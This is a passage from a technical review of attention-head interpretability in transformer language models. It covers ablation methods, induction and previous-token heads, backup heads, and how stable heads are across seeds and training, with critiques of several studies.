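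Attention heads can be individually recognisable even when many share a type. The 11 heads in Pythia 410M with an induction selectivity of at least 50 share the task of induction, and the highest value among them is 203, compared with 681 in the 124-million-parameter model. With 256 tokens, these values correspond to weights of about 0.44 and 0.73. But each of the 11 heads shows the induction pattern by itself, so a researcher could recognise what any one of them does by examining it alone.

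Attention superposition would be much harder to find with the usual scores. Suppose ten heads each give 0.10 of their attention to the induction target and use the rest for other tasks. With 256 tokens, each has a selectivity of about 28, so all ten are just below Xu's cutoff of 30. If their OV circuits copy in the same direction, together they could write as much as one head that gave the target all its attention. The model would then repeat text well, even though none of its heads would count as induction heads under this cutoff.

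An attention head can be polysemantic without superposition, unlike a neuron in an MLP layer. A neuron can write in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write in many directions, so it could use one set for years and another for line breaks, and later layers could distinguish the two from its output alone. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether their polysemantic head works this way or shares its behaviours with other heads.

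If heads can combine several behaviours and also share them, the single head may be the wrong unit to label. Several methods try to replace a layer's heads with a larger number of simpler units that each write in only one direction. In principle, these units can separate the behaviours of a polysemantic head and reunite a behaviour spread over several heads. However, they have trouble with copying, because a head that can copy any token has to write in many directions. These methods therefore split ordinary induction into many pieces, even where a single head performs it and the induction score would have identified that head.

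## Testing the labels by ablation

Labels such as "induction head" and "previous-token head" describe where a head attends, but people often assume they also describe what it contributes. Ablation can test this assumption. If it holds, removing an induction head should make the model worse at continuing repeated text, and more so than removing other heads would. The result also depends on how the researcher removes the head and how well the rest of the model compensates.

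### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Zero ablation replaces the vector that a head adds to the residual stream with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the name circuit in GPT-2 small, is resampling restricted to particular routes through the model.

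These methods remove different parts of a head's output. Suppose the output is m + d, where m is its average over the reference inputs and d varies from input to input. The table below shows how much each method changes the output, where s² is the average squared length of d. The last column gives the change for a head where m has length 10 and d has length 1.

| Ablation | Average squared change | Example |
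|---|---|---|
| Zero | ‖m‖² + s² | 101 |
| Mean | s² | 1 |
| Resampling | 2s² | 2 |

A strong sink head may write nearly the same vector every time. Zero ablation removes that vector, and if later layers have adapted to it, the head will look important even though it passes on no information about the text. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why zero ablation gave noisy results in their work. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the head's output.

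Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average, which can be a vector that the head never writes. For example, a head that copies one of two names would write half of each on average. Resampling always inserts a realistic output, but that output may carry the wrong name, so the measured damage includes the effect of adding the wrong name as well as the effect of removing the right one.

The choice of reference inputs also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had used sentences with a repeated name, the average output of a duplicate-token head would still have contained the information that some name occurred twice. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, to preserve grammatical information unrelated to the names.

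A researcher can change only a head's attention pattern, as in the test that made head 1.4 attend only to BOS, or remove a head while holding every pattern fixed. Olsson and colleagues regard the second method as a principled way to measure a head's contribution in attention-only models, because the model is almost linear once the patterns are frozen. However, a previous-token head supports induction by changing the later head's keys, which act only through the pattern, so removing it with the patterns frozen would leave induction largely intact.

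### Placing the intervention before the output projection

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The model joins them into a vector of 768 entries and multiplies it by the output projection matrix. Setting a head's 64 entries to zero before this multiplication removes exactly that head's contribution. After the multiplication, every entry is a sum over all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 entries at that point removes part of every head's output and leaves most of the intended head's output in place.

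This mistake is easy to make because common software lets a researcher modify the output of a whole attention block with a few lines of code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found it in an existing program and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the wrong placement correlated at 0.057 with those from the right one, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no overlap.

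The correlation is stronger evidence than the lack of overlap, because two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would share no top-five heads about 84% of the time. A ranking from the wrong placement therefore gives almost no information about individual heads. Other researchers could copy the test in Huang's code that checks whether the intervention zeroes the requested head's entries in the input to the projection and leaves the others unchanged.

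### Matched controls and task specificity

In Huang's main task, a short copying exercise, the model receives four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to predict the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these right. With accuracy this close to its ceiling, the model could become considerably less confident without the score falling, because an answer counts as correct as long as it remains the most likely token.

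Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct word, which averages −0.83 nats, or a typical probability of about 0.44. Ablating the five heads with the largest effects on 100 examples reduced the log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats on another 100. That would lower a probability of 0.44 to 0.29, which could still be the highest in the vocabulary.

Using separate examples for selection and measurement matters because the top-ranked heads in any noisy ranking tend to look better than they are. Here the two halves ranked the heads very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Huang also compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with 1,000 sets that excluded the five candidates but had the same number of heads in each layer. The average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, respectively, and no set of either kind had as large an effect as the candidates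 (p = 0.001 for both comparisons).

These controls show that the five heads matter for copying, but not that they matter only for copying. To test this, Huang removed the same heads and measured the effect on simple addition. The log-probability of the correct sum fell by about 0.27 nats, which was 0.139 nats less than the effect on copying. About 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference between the tasks (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

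Addition is a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small gets none of the sums right. Ablation can still lower the log-probability, but the drop may reflect worse predictions about what kind of token comes next rather than damage to arithmetic. A second task that the model can do would be more informative. In DistilGPT2, the same comparison did favour copying, by 0.492 nats compared with a random average of 0.023 (p = 0.001).

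The results for GPT-2 small are enough to say that these heads contribute to performance on the copying task, but not enough to call them copying heads. Huang doesn't claim that they compute induction. Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the effect could come from removing a constant output.

### Why a causal ranking can disagree with an attention score

Huang's top five are heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. They don't include 5.5 and 6.9, two well-known induction heads in GPT-2 small. Three of the five are in the first layer, where a head can't perform induction.

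First-layer heads can rank highly because removing one changes the input to all later heads and MLPs, including the induction heads. The damage to addition fits this explanation. Such a head would have a low attention score for induction but a high causal ranking on an induction task, and both results would be correct.

The ranking can also miss real induction heads. Huang removed one head at a time, so 0.412 nats is the average of five separate effects, not the effect of removing five heads together. If heads 5.5 and 6.9 both attend to the right word and copy it, either can still do so when the other is removed. Neither would then rank highly, even if removing both would be very damaging.

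The copying task may not depend on induction alone. The correct word is always four tokens before the final position, so a head that attends a fixed distance back could find it. It is also the only one of the four words that hasn't occurred twice, so heads that suppress repeated words could help, as they do in the name task.

An induction score predicts where a head attends on repeated text. The head's causal rank under ablation depends on the size of its output, which other heads are available and what the task requires, so the two measurements can disagree without either being wrong.

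### Separating induction heads from previous-token heads

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests groups of heads. In the 124-million-parameter model, Xu removed six of the heads that ranked highest by the variety of their outputs over training. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair A B and later a second A, after which the model had to predict B.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
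| None | 16.1% |
| Six selected heads | 0.85% |
| Six random heads from the same layers | 10.6% |
| All heads in those layers | 0% |

Removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the control. Xu describes the effect as about four times larger, but these figures give a ratio of 2.8. The control also eliminated about a third of the model's correct answers, so removing any six heads in these layers would probably cause part of the damage.

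Only three of the six heads (8.5, 8.8 and 8.10) are induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The other three (1.9, 1.11 and 6.10) are previous-token heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. From the group result alone, all six would have looked like equally important parts of an induction circuit. The individual results support the induction label for the three heads in layer 8, which have both the expected attention pattern and a clear effect on the task.

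The previous-token heads may still matter despite their small effects. An induction head could receive information about the previous token from several earlier heads, so losing one might make little difference. Xu found signs of this in three larger models by removing eight or nine previous-token heads together. Induction accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE 1B-7B.

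The two-head account of induction predicts this, but the controls are weak. The control accuracies are identical to those Xu reports for removing three or four induction heads, even though the previous-token groups contain more heads and are distributed differently across layers, so Xu seems to have reused the earlier controls. The results are consistent with previous-token heads supporting induction, but they don't rule out general damage from removing eight or nine heads.

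### Baselines near the floor

The low starting accuracies are a further problem. Each percentage comes from 2,000 sequences. The next table shows the numbers of correct answers behind the percentages for the removal of the induction heads, which Xu selected with a selectivity cutoff of 50.

| Model | Heads removed | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
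| OLMo 1B | 3 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

In OLMo, removing the induction heads reduced the number of correct answers by 19, while removing random heads increased it by 24. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated almost three quarters of the correct answers. The Pythia result is more convincing, with correct answers falling from 81 to 5 when the induction heads were removed, but the intact model fails on about 96% of sequences. This supports the claim that these heads matter for the few sequences the model can complete, but provides little evidence about how the model handles repetition when it succeeds reliably.

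The low accuracy probably comes from the test, which repeats only one token. All but the smallest Pythia model got over 90% right on Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying test, which repeats five words. A baseline that high would leave more room to compare induction heads with controls.

A single random control can also mislead. Xu repeated the control for a larger group of heads, those with an induction selectivity of at least 10, using eight new random draws for each model. In Pythia 1B, accuracy after random removal ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, with a mean of 8.02%. The original draw had given 36.05%, nine times the intact model's accuracy. Xu tested several explanations for this increase and found no consistent mechanism. In OLMo, the eight new results ranged from 0.75% to 1.95%, so one draw would have been adequate.

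Xu's test on ordinary web text provides better evidence for OLMoE. It uses positions where the correct next token has already appeared in the text. Removing the four induction heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as the matched control did, and the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. The logit can keep falling after accuracy has reached zero, so it is less vulnerable to floor effects.

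### Redundant heads

The 51-million-parameter model is a clearer example of several heads sharing a task. In one copy, four first-layer heads retrieve the secret code from earlier in the text. The table gives the results at training step 4,000.

| Heads removed | Code accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| 0.3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| 0.6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| 0.14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
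| 0.15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four control heads in the first layer | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 first-layer heads | 0.129 | 3.963 |

The accuracy losses from removing the four heads one at a time add up to 0.366, but removing them together lowers accuracy by 0.692. Someone who tested only head 0.3 would see accuracy drop by 0.012 and might conclude that the head had no part in retrieving the code.

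Ablating the four retrieval heads and ablating the four control heads have similar effects on the loss on ordinary text, but only ablating the retrieval heads affects recall of the code. This helps show that the effect is specific to recall. The comparison is a better basis for a task label than Huang's comparison with addition, because the model can both predict ordinary text and recall the code. Together with the heads' attention to the code, it justifies calling them retrieval heads as a group.

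Heads can be redundant for accuracy even if none changes its behaviour when another is ablated, because accuracy changes only when the correct token loses its lead. Suppose four heads each add 2 to the correct token's logit, regardless of the others, and that without them this logit would be 5 below its strongest rival's. With all four heads, the correct token leads by 3. Without one, it leads by 1 and the answer is still right. Without two, it trails by 1 and the answer is wrong.

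Xu also took the heads selected in each copy of the model and removed the heads with the same numbers from other copies, which had different random starting points. In the table for two of the copies, removing the heads with the same numbers as the four above lowered the second copy's accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251. That is slightly more than removing the second copy's own selected heads, which lowered it to 0.273. These results contradict the claim in a figure caption that heads identified in one copy have no effect in another.

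The caption is therefore wrong for this pair, but the table doesn't show that the four heads retrieve the code in both copies. The second copy's random control comes from layers 6 and 7, where it had little effect. There is no control from the first layer, so the loss could come from general damage to early processing.

Redundancy can also affect comparisons between models. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether training that encourages induction makes a model rely on it more. They trained some models on natural text alone and others on natural text with inserted sequences of 20 random tokens repeated once, which they added less and less often as training went on. They then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or an equal number of random heads, and measured the relative change in accuracy on simple tasks that the model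 must learn from examples in its prompt.

| Model size | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Added repeats, induction heads removed | Added repeats, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that the added repeats spread induction over more heads, so the model depends less on each. This is plausible, but the ablation is a crude test of it. They describe removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, with at least one per layer. No layer has more than 24 heads, so this means removing one head per layer, or 12 of 144 in the smallest model. In the natural-text version, only three of those 12 heads had a positive induction score, so most of the removed heads weren't induction heads.

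The 17% improvement after random removal also shows how much these results can vary for reasons unrelated to induction. At 1 billion parameters, the pattern and the dependence went together, since the model trained on natural text had both the broader induction pattern and the larger loss after ablation. The study supports the limited warning that higher induction scores after a training change don't by themselves show that the model relies more on the heads.

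### Backup heads

Some heads take over a function only after other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they removed all three name movers, the heads that supply "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. The model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits, fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, which they called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy them, one attends more to the first "John", and the last seems to track the subjects of clauses. An attention score from the intact model could therefore miss some of the heads that take over.

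Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so trains the model to work without them. Copy suppression could also contribute. Ablating the two name movers in layer 9 leaves head 10.7 with less of a prediction to suppress, so part of the lost logit returns.

Backup heads make it hard to check whether an explanation includes every relevant part. A common check is to keep only the proposed circuit, mean-ablate everything else and compare the result with the full model. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues passes this test fairly well, with an average logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads comes within 0.1, even though it omits heads that the model can use.

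They therefore added a test of completeness. Let C be the circuit, M the full model and K any set of heads in the circuit. If F is the average logit difference, then

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. If K contains the name movers, the smaller circuit fails while the full model carries on, which exposes the missing backups. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole types of head. But a search for the worst sets found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this circuit must leave out something important.

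If removing a name mover hurts performance only slightly, the model doesn't need that head to complete the sentence. The label may still be correct, because it describes what the head does in the intact model.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Researchers have also used ablation to test whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, with conflicting results. They disagree partly because they define in-context learning differently. Many use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model performs a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which Yin and Steinhardt (2025) call the token-loss difference in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*

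In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot learning in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model had to decide whether four letters followed a pattern such as XHXH. The labels were "Foo" and "Bar", so the model could not rely on their meanings. The next table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score about 50%. Each intervention affects 3% of the model's heads.

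| Model | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the induction heads, so the difference isn't due to layer position. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked induction attention without removing the heads, by stopping each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. In Llama, this did about as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM it did more. One possible reason is that the softmax moves the blocked attention to other tokens, so the head writes misleading information, whereas mean ablation replaces its output with a fixed average.

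These results show that the selected heads and their attention matter for the task, but they don't isolate token matching. In the letter tasks, the block covered attention to labels, line breaks and colons. It would impair any head that reads the labels of earlier examples, whether or not the head finds them by induction. Crosbie and Shutova also selected heads only by their attention on repeated random tokens, which they acknowledge is a proxy for a true induction head.

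Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, they gave a model prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts for that task. The function-vector score is

P(correct answer, output replaced) − P(correct answer, shuffled prompt).

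A head has a high function-vector score if its output alone helps the model perform the task without useful examples. In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads on this score overlapped little with the top 2% on the induction score. Seven models had no overlap, and the other five had 5% to 15%. The two scores are still related. In most of the models, function-vector heads typically have higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads rank similarly high on the function-vector score.

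Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads lowered it most. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test without removing any head in the other group's top 2%. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, but removing induction heads now had little effect, and in models above 1 billion parameters it was no worse than removing random heads. They conclude that earlier studies probably attributed to induction heads the effects of heads that have both properties.

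This explanation can't account for any effect of induction heads in the seven models without overlap when researchers remove 2% of the heads or fewer. The rule spares no heads in that range, so both versions of the test remove the same ones.

The method of selection also favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score measures its attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt selected heads and tested them on different tasks, which avoids choosing heads that suit only the test tasks. But function-vector heads still have the advantage of being selected by their effect on the model's answers. A fairer comparison would also select induction heads by a causal measure, such as their effect on copying repeated text.

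Yin and Steinhardt's findings don't directly contradict those of Crosbie and Shutova, who used other models and tasks and didn't measure function-vector scores. Some of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed could have had both high induction scores and high function-vector scores. Their results support the claim that heads with high induction scores can matter for few-shot learning, but given Yin and Steinhardt's results, we can't safely assume that induction is the reason.

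The token-loss difference gives another ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning by this measure. If a removal raises the loss at token 50 from 3.0 to 3.5 and at token 500 from 2.6 to 2.9, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6 even though the loss is higher at both positions. Their explanation is that earlier text can help with tokens that the damaged model no longer predicts in the ordinary way.

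Neither ranking holds well in small models. In Pythia 70M, removing induction heads affected few-shot accuracy about as much as removing function-vector heads, and function-vector scores were very low. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either group changed the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did.

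## Stability across seeds, training and data

Researchers usually compute a head's scores from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) of one trained model. The same head may have scored differently earlier in training, and a second model trained in the same way may have no matching head. To test this, researchers retrain the model with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights, compare checkpoints from one training run, or change the training data. The results so far suggest that types of heads reappear more reliably than individual heads keep their roles.

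### Matching heads between models

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so exchanging two heads along with all their weights leaves the predictions unchanged. The previous-token head of one seed can therefore have any number in another. BLOOM is an exception because ALiBi ties each head number to its own slope. Layer numbers are easier to compare because each layer uses the outputs of earlier layers.

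Attention patterns can be compared across seeds when both models read the same prompt, because A[i,j] then refers to the same pair of tokens in each. Weights are harder to compare because two seeds can store the same information along different directions of the residual stream. A measure such as the Projection Kernel, which compares directions within one model, therefore lacks the shared coordinates it would need to compare two.

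It also isn't obvious what makes two heads in different models "the same", since they can match in one respect and differ in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways they can correspond. They can perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, form at a similar depth, connect to the same kinds of heads, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

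### Previous-token heads across seeds

Trott examined when and how deep in the network previous-token heads appear in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds of each. The inputs were sentences from ten English stories. For each model, Trott tracked the highest previous-token score of any head across 16 checkpoints.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depends only on the training step explains 95% of the variation in the highest score. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

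The timing is less exact than these figures might make it seem. Every curve starts low and rises once, so two curves can correlate strongly even if one rises hundreds of steps after the other. The fitted curve places the rise between steps 512 and 2,000, a fourfold range with few checkpoints.

Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Part of the difference in peaks could come from taking the highest score across heads, because the largest model has 384 heads and the smallest only 24.

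The depth varied more than the timing. In Pythia 14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the highest scores tended somewhat to come from middle layers. The findings about depth changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, but the findings about timing stayed the same.

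Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split in Pythia 14M with a different test. They used sentences with an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured attention from the noun to the adjective. They also measured how well the model separates the two meanings by comparing the distances between its vectors for "lamb" with human judgements of how related the meanings are.

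In all nine seeds, attention to the adjective increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the model's separation of meanings changed sharply at similar checkpoints. The head with the most attention to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. This study used all 154 available checkpoints, so it is better evidence than Trott's coarser series that the timing is similar across seeds.

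A head that attends from "lamb" to "marinated" may just be a previous-token head. To check, Rivière and Trott inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". They examined two heads in the main version of Pythia 14M, 3.1 and 3.2 (counting both numbers from 1). Both attended to the adjective in the original sentences, with head 3.2 giving it 0.76 of its attention. With the extra words, head 3.2 attended mostly to "of", as a previous-token head would, but head 3.1 still attended to the adjective.

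The importance of heads 3.1 and 3.2 also changed during training. Rivière and Trott disabled each head by setting its query and key weights to zero, so that the tokens no longer determined where it attended. Disabling head 3.1 did more damage early in training, and disabling head 3.2 did more later, a pattern they call "passing the baton". On average, the share of its original performance that the model kept was 0.21 lower after disabling one or both of these heads than after disabling control heads in the same layer.

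But they did this only in the main version. For the other seeds, the match is based only on attention, so we don't know whether the corresponding heads in layers 3 and 4 have the same effect.

### Comparing whole attention patterns

A previous-token score can find previous-token heads in a new seed, but many heads have no such label. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore compared complete attention patterns in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 kinds of model with up to 12 layers, some without MLPs. Each kind had 50 retrained copies, except those the size of GPT-2 small, which had five.

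They treat each pattern as one long list of weights. For head h in one model and head g in another, the similarity is

s(h,g) = average over prompts of the cosine between A_h and A_g.

The cosine is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when no weight is positive in both. Head h's best match in the other model is the head in the same layer with the highest s(h,g), and

stability of h = average over the other models of max s(h,g), with the maximum over g.

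In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1, dropped to about 0.70 in layer 5, and was higher again in later layers. The least stable layer was generally around the middle in the 8- and 12-layer models. Heads in the middle layers were also the least similar to other heads in the same layer.

Shifts between layers explain little of the dip. A head can form in a neighbouring layer, as it does in Pythia 14M, so a comparison restricted to layer 3 would miss the same kind of head in layer 4. But when Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, stability rose only slightly.

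The value of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads return, and even quite different heads can have a high cosine. Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly and another that gives all its attention to a single key in every row. Over n tokens, their cosine is

√(H_n/n), where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

The baseline falls from 0.68 for 5 tokens to 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls as prompts get longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of that fall probably comes from the lower baseline.

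The matching rule can also overstate agreement because it doesn't require one-to-one pairs. If one model has four previous-token heads and another has only one, all four match that one almost perfectly. The score then shows that both models have this type of head, but not that they have different numbers of them, which one-to-one matching would show.

Bali and colleagues also compared training with Adam and with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. AdamW clearly increased stability in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but only slightly in shallower models with MLPs. Perplexity hardly changed. They had noticed that layers with larger query weights tend to be less stable, and they suggest that weight decay helps by limiting weight growth.

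Sinks are another possible explanation. Gu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay produced more of them. The attention patterns of any two strong sink heads have a cosine close to 1, so a model could score as more stable because more of its heads attend to the first position, even if its other heads are no more alike. Removing the first column and rescaling the rows before comparing patterns would separate the two explanations.

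Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time and compared the increase in perplexity with each head's stability. In deeper layers, removing unstable heads tended to increase perplexity more than removing stable ones, but the correlations were small and noisy.

They also found that the residual stream was more similar across seeds than the attention patterns were, which would help explain how models with different heads make similar predictions. But they measured the two on different scales. They compared attention patterns with cosine similarity and the residual stream with centred kernel alignment, which compares how a model's vectors relate to one another and ignores any rotation of the whole space. A centred kernel alignment of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.7 would not alone show which part of the model is more stable.

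### Turnover of induction heads during training

Heads can also change roles within one training run. Xu examined this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, defining the circuit at each checkpoint as the heads with an induction selectivity of at least 50. The formation circuit is the circuit at the first checkpoint where any head reaches that threshold. Xu compares it with the final circuit using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no heads in common.

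The overlap is 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The counts below follow from these values, the sizes of the final circuits and the heads that Xu lists as lost.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the formation circuit | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Kept until the end | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lost | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Added later | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Jaccard index | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

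OLMo has the same overlap as Pythia, but it gains induction heads and loses none. The evidence that induction heads lose their pattern therefore comes from six heads in two models. In OLMoE, for example, the selectivity of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 to 3 (head 7.15) and from 156 to 1 (head 6.1).

A drifting baseline is unlikely to explain this. At five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of Xu's null distribution stayed between 1.45 and 2.08. The cutoff matters somewhat more, but the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for cutoffs from 30 to 100.

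A search for induction heads early in training would find many of the final ones, but also some heads that later lose the induction pattern. At least two thirds of the final heads already pass the cutoff after 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 41 billion in OLMoE, which is 0.3% to 2% of training. OLMoE's earliest published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so other heads could have gained and lost the pattern before then.

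Sinks are more permanent. In all three models, a head that became a sink was still one at every later checkpoint.

Of the lost induction heads, all three in Pythia and head 10.2 in OLMoE became sinks, while heads 7.15 and 6.1 in OLMoE became duplicate-token heads. To see whether the lost heads still contributed to induction, Xu removed them and measured accuracy on the test with one repeated token. The table gives the change in percentage points.

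| Heads removed | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three former induction heads, now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction circuit | not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: all three former induction heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: head 6.1, now a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: head 10.2, now a sink | not given | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: induction heads added later | −1.7 | −4.3 |
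| OLMoE: head 3.15, always a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.2 |

Former induction heads that became sinks no longer matter for this test, while those that became duplicate-token heads apparently still do. Xu concludes that a head's later role determines whether it remains useful for induction. Both outcomes occur in OLMoE, which supports this conclusion because a difference between architectures can't explain them.

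The evidence for the sinks is stronger in Pythia than in OLMoE. In Pythia, removing the three heads did great damage early in training and none at the end. In OLMoE, head 10.2 had a selectivity of only 59 at formation, or about 0.19 of its attention. Without a separate result from that time, we can't tell whether the head ever mattered much.

The intact models' low accuracy on this test is again a limitation, because a loss of 3.1 points is calculated from few correct answers. Xu compared each result with four to eight random removals from the same layers. Removing head 3.15 lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while the random removals lowered it by 0.48 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The difference is clear, although so few random removals give only a rough idea of the normal variation.

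Xu explains the duplicate-token heads by suggesting that finding the earlier occurrence of a token is itself a step of induction. This is true of GPT-2's second induction mechanism but not of the more familiar one, which relies on a previous-token head. The ablations don't show which mechanism OLMoE uses. The duplicate-token heads could also signal that a token has recurred, making later heads more likely to copy. Path patching from these heads to the keys and queries of the later induction heads would help decide between these possibilities.

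Xu expects different heads to change roles in another training run. Only OLMoE shows the change from induction to duplicate-token attention. The broader pattern resembles that in Pythia 14M, which kept an ability while its reliance on particular heads shifted.

### Switching the training data

A circuit could also change when the training text changes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tests this on the 124-million-parameter model, which trained for 17,600 steps on FineWeb and then continued on OpenWebText. At the end of the first phase, five heads (7.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.10) had an induction selectivity of at least 50. After 8,000 steps on the new text, only the same five heads met this threshold, so the Jaccard index was 1.00. Their selectivities stayed roughly constant, and the share of BOS heads was 20.1% in both phases.

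This is a mild test because FineWeb and OpenWebText both consist of English web pages, and the model was already well trained when the data changed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* puts the second phase at about 0.5 billion tokens. If 17,600 steps covered FineWeb's 10 billion tokens once and the batch size stayed the same, the second phase's 8,000 steps would be closer to 4.5 billion. Either amount is small compared with the hundreds of billions of tokens over which Pythia 1B's circuit changed.

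There was also no copy that continued training on FineWeb for comparison. Switching to similar text did not disturb the circuit, but the experiment did not test code or another language.

The test measured selectivity on the same kind of random tokens in both phases. It therefore checks whether training on new text changed the heads, not whether they behave alike on both kinds of text. A head could keep its score on random tokens while contributing more to predictions on one kind of text than on the other.

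### Learning coefficients as an independent check

In the two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, behavioural scores can be compared with a method that ignores attention patterns. Based on their attention patterns, heads 0.1 and 0.4 are previous-token heads, 0.5 is a current-token head, and 1.6 and 1.7 are induction heads. The researchers call the other 11 heads multigram heads because removing them tends to harm the prediction of common token sequences, with or without gaps.

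*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* compares these labels with a measure of each head's complexity. The measure reflects how precisely training had to set the head's weights. If many settings near the trained one give almost the same loss, specifying the head takes little information.

Let vol(t) be the volume of nearby settings of one head's weights that change the loss by less than t, with all the other weights in the model fixed. The weight-refined local learning coefficient is

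λ = −lim log₂[vol(t/2) / vol(t)], as t approaches 0.

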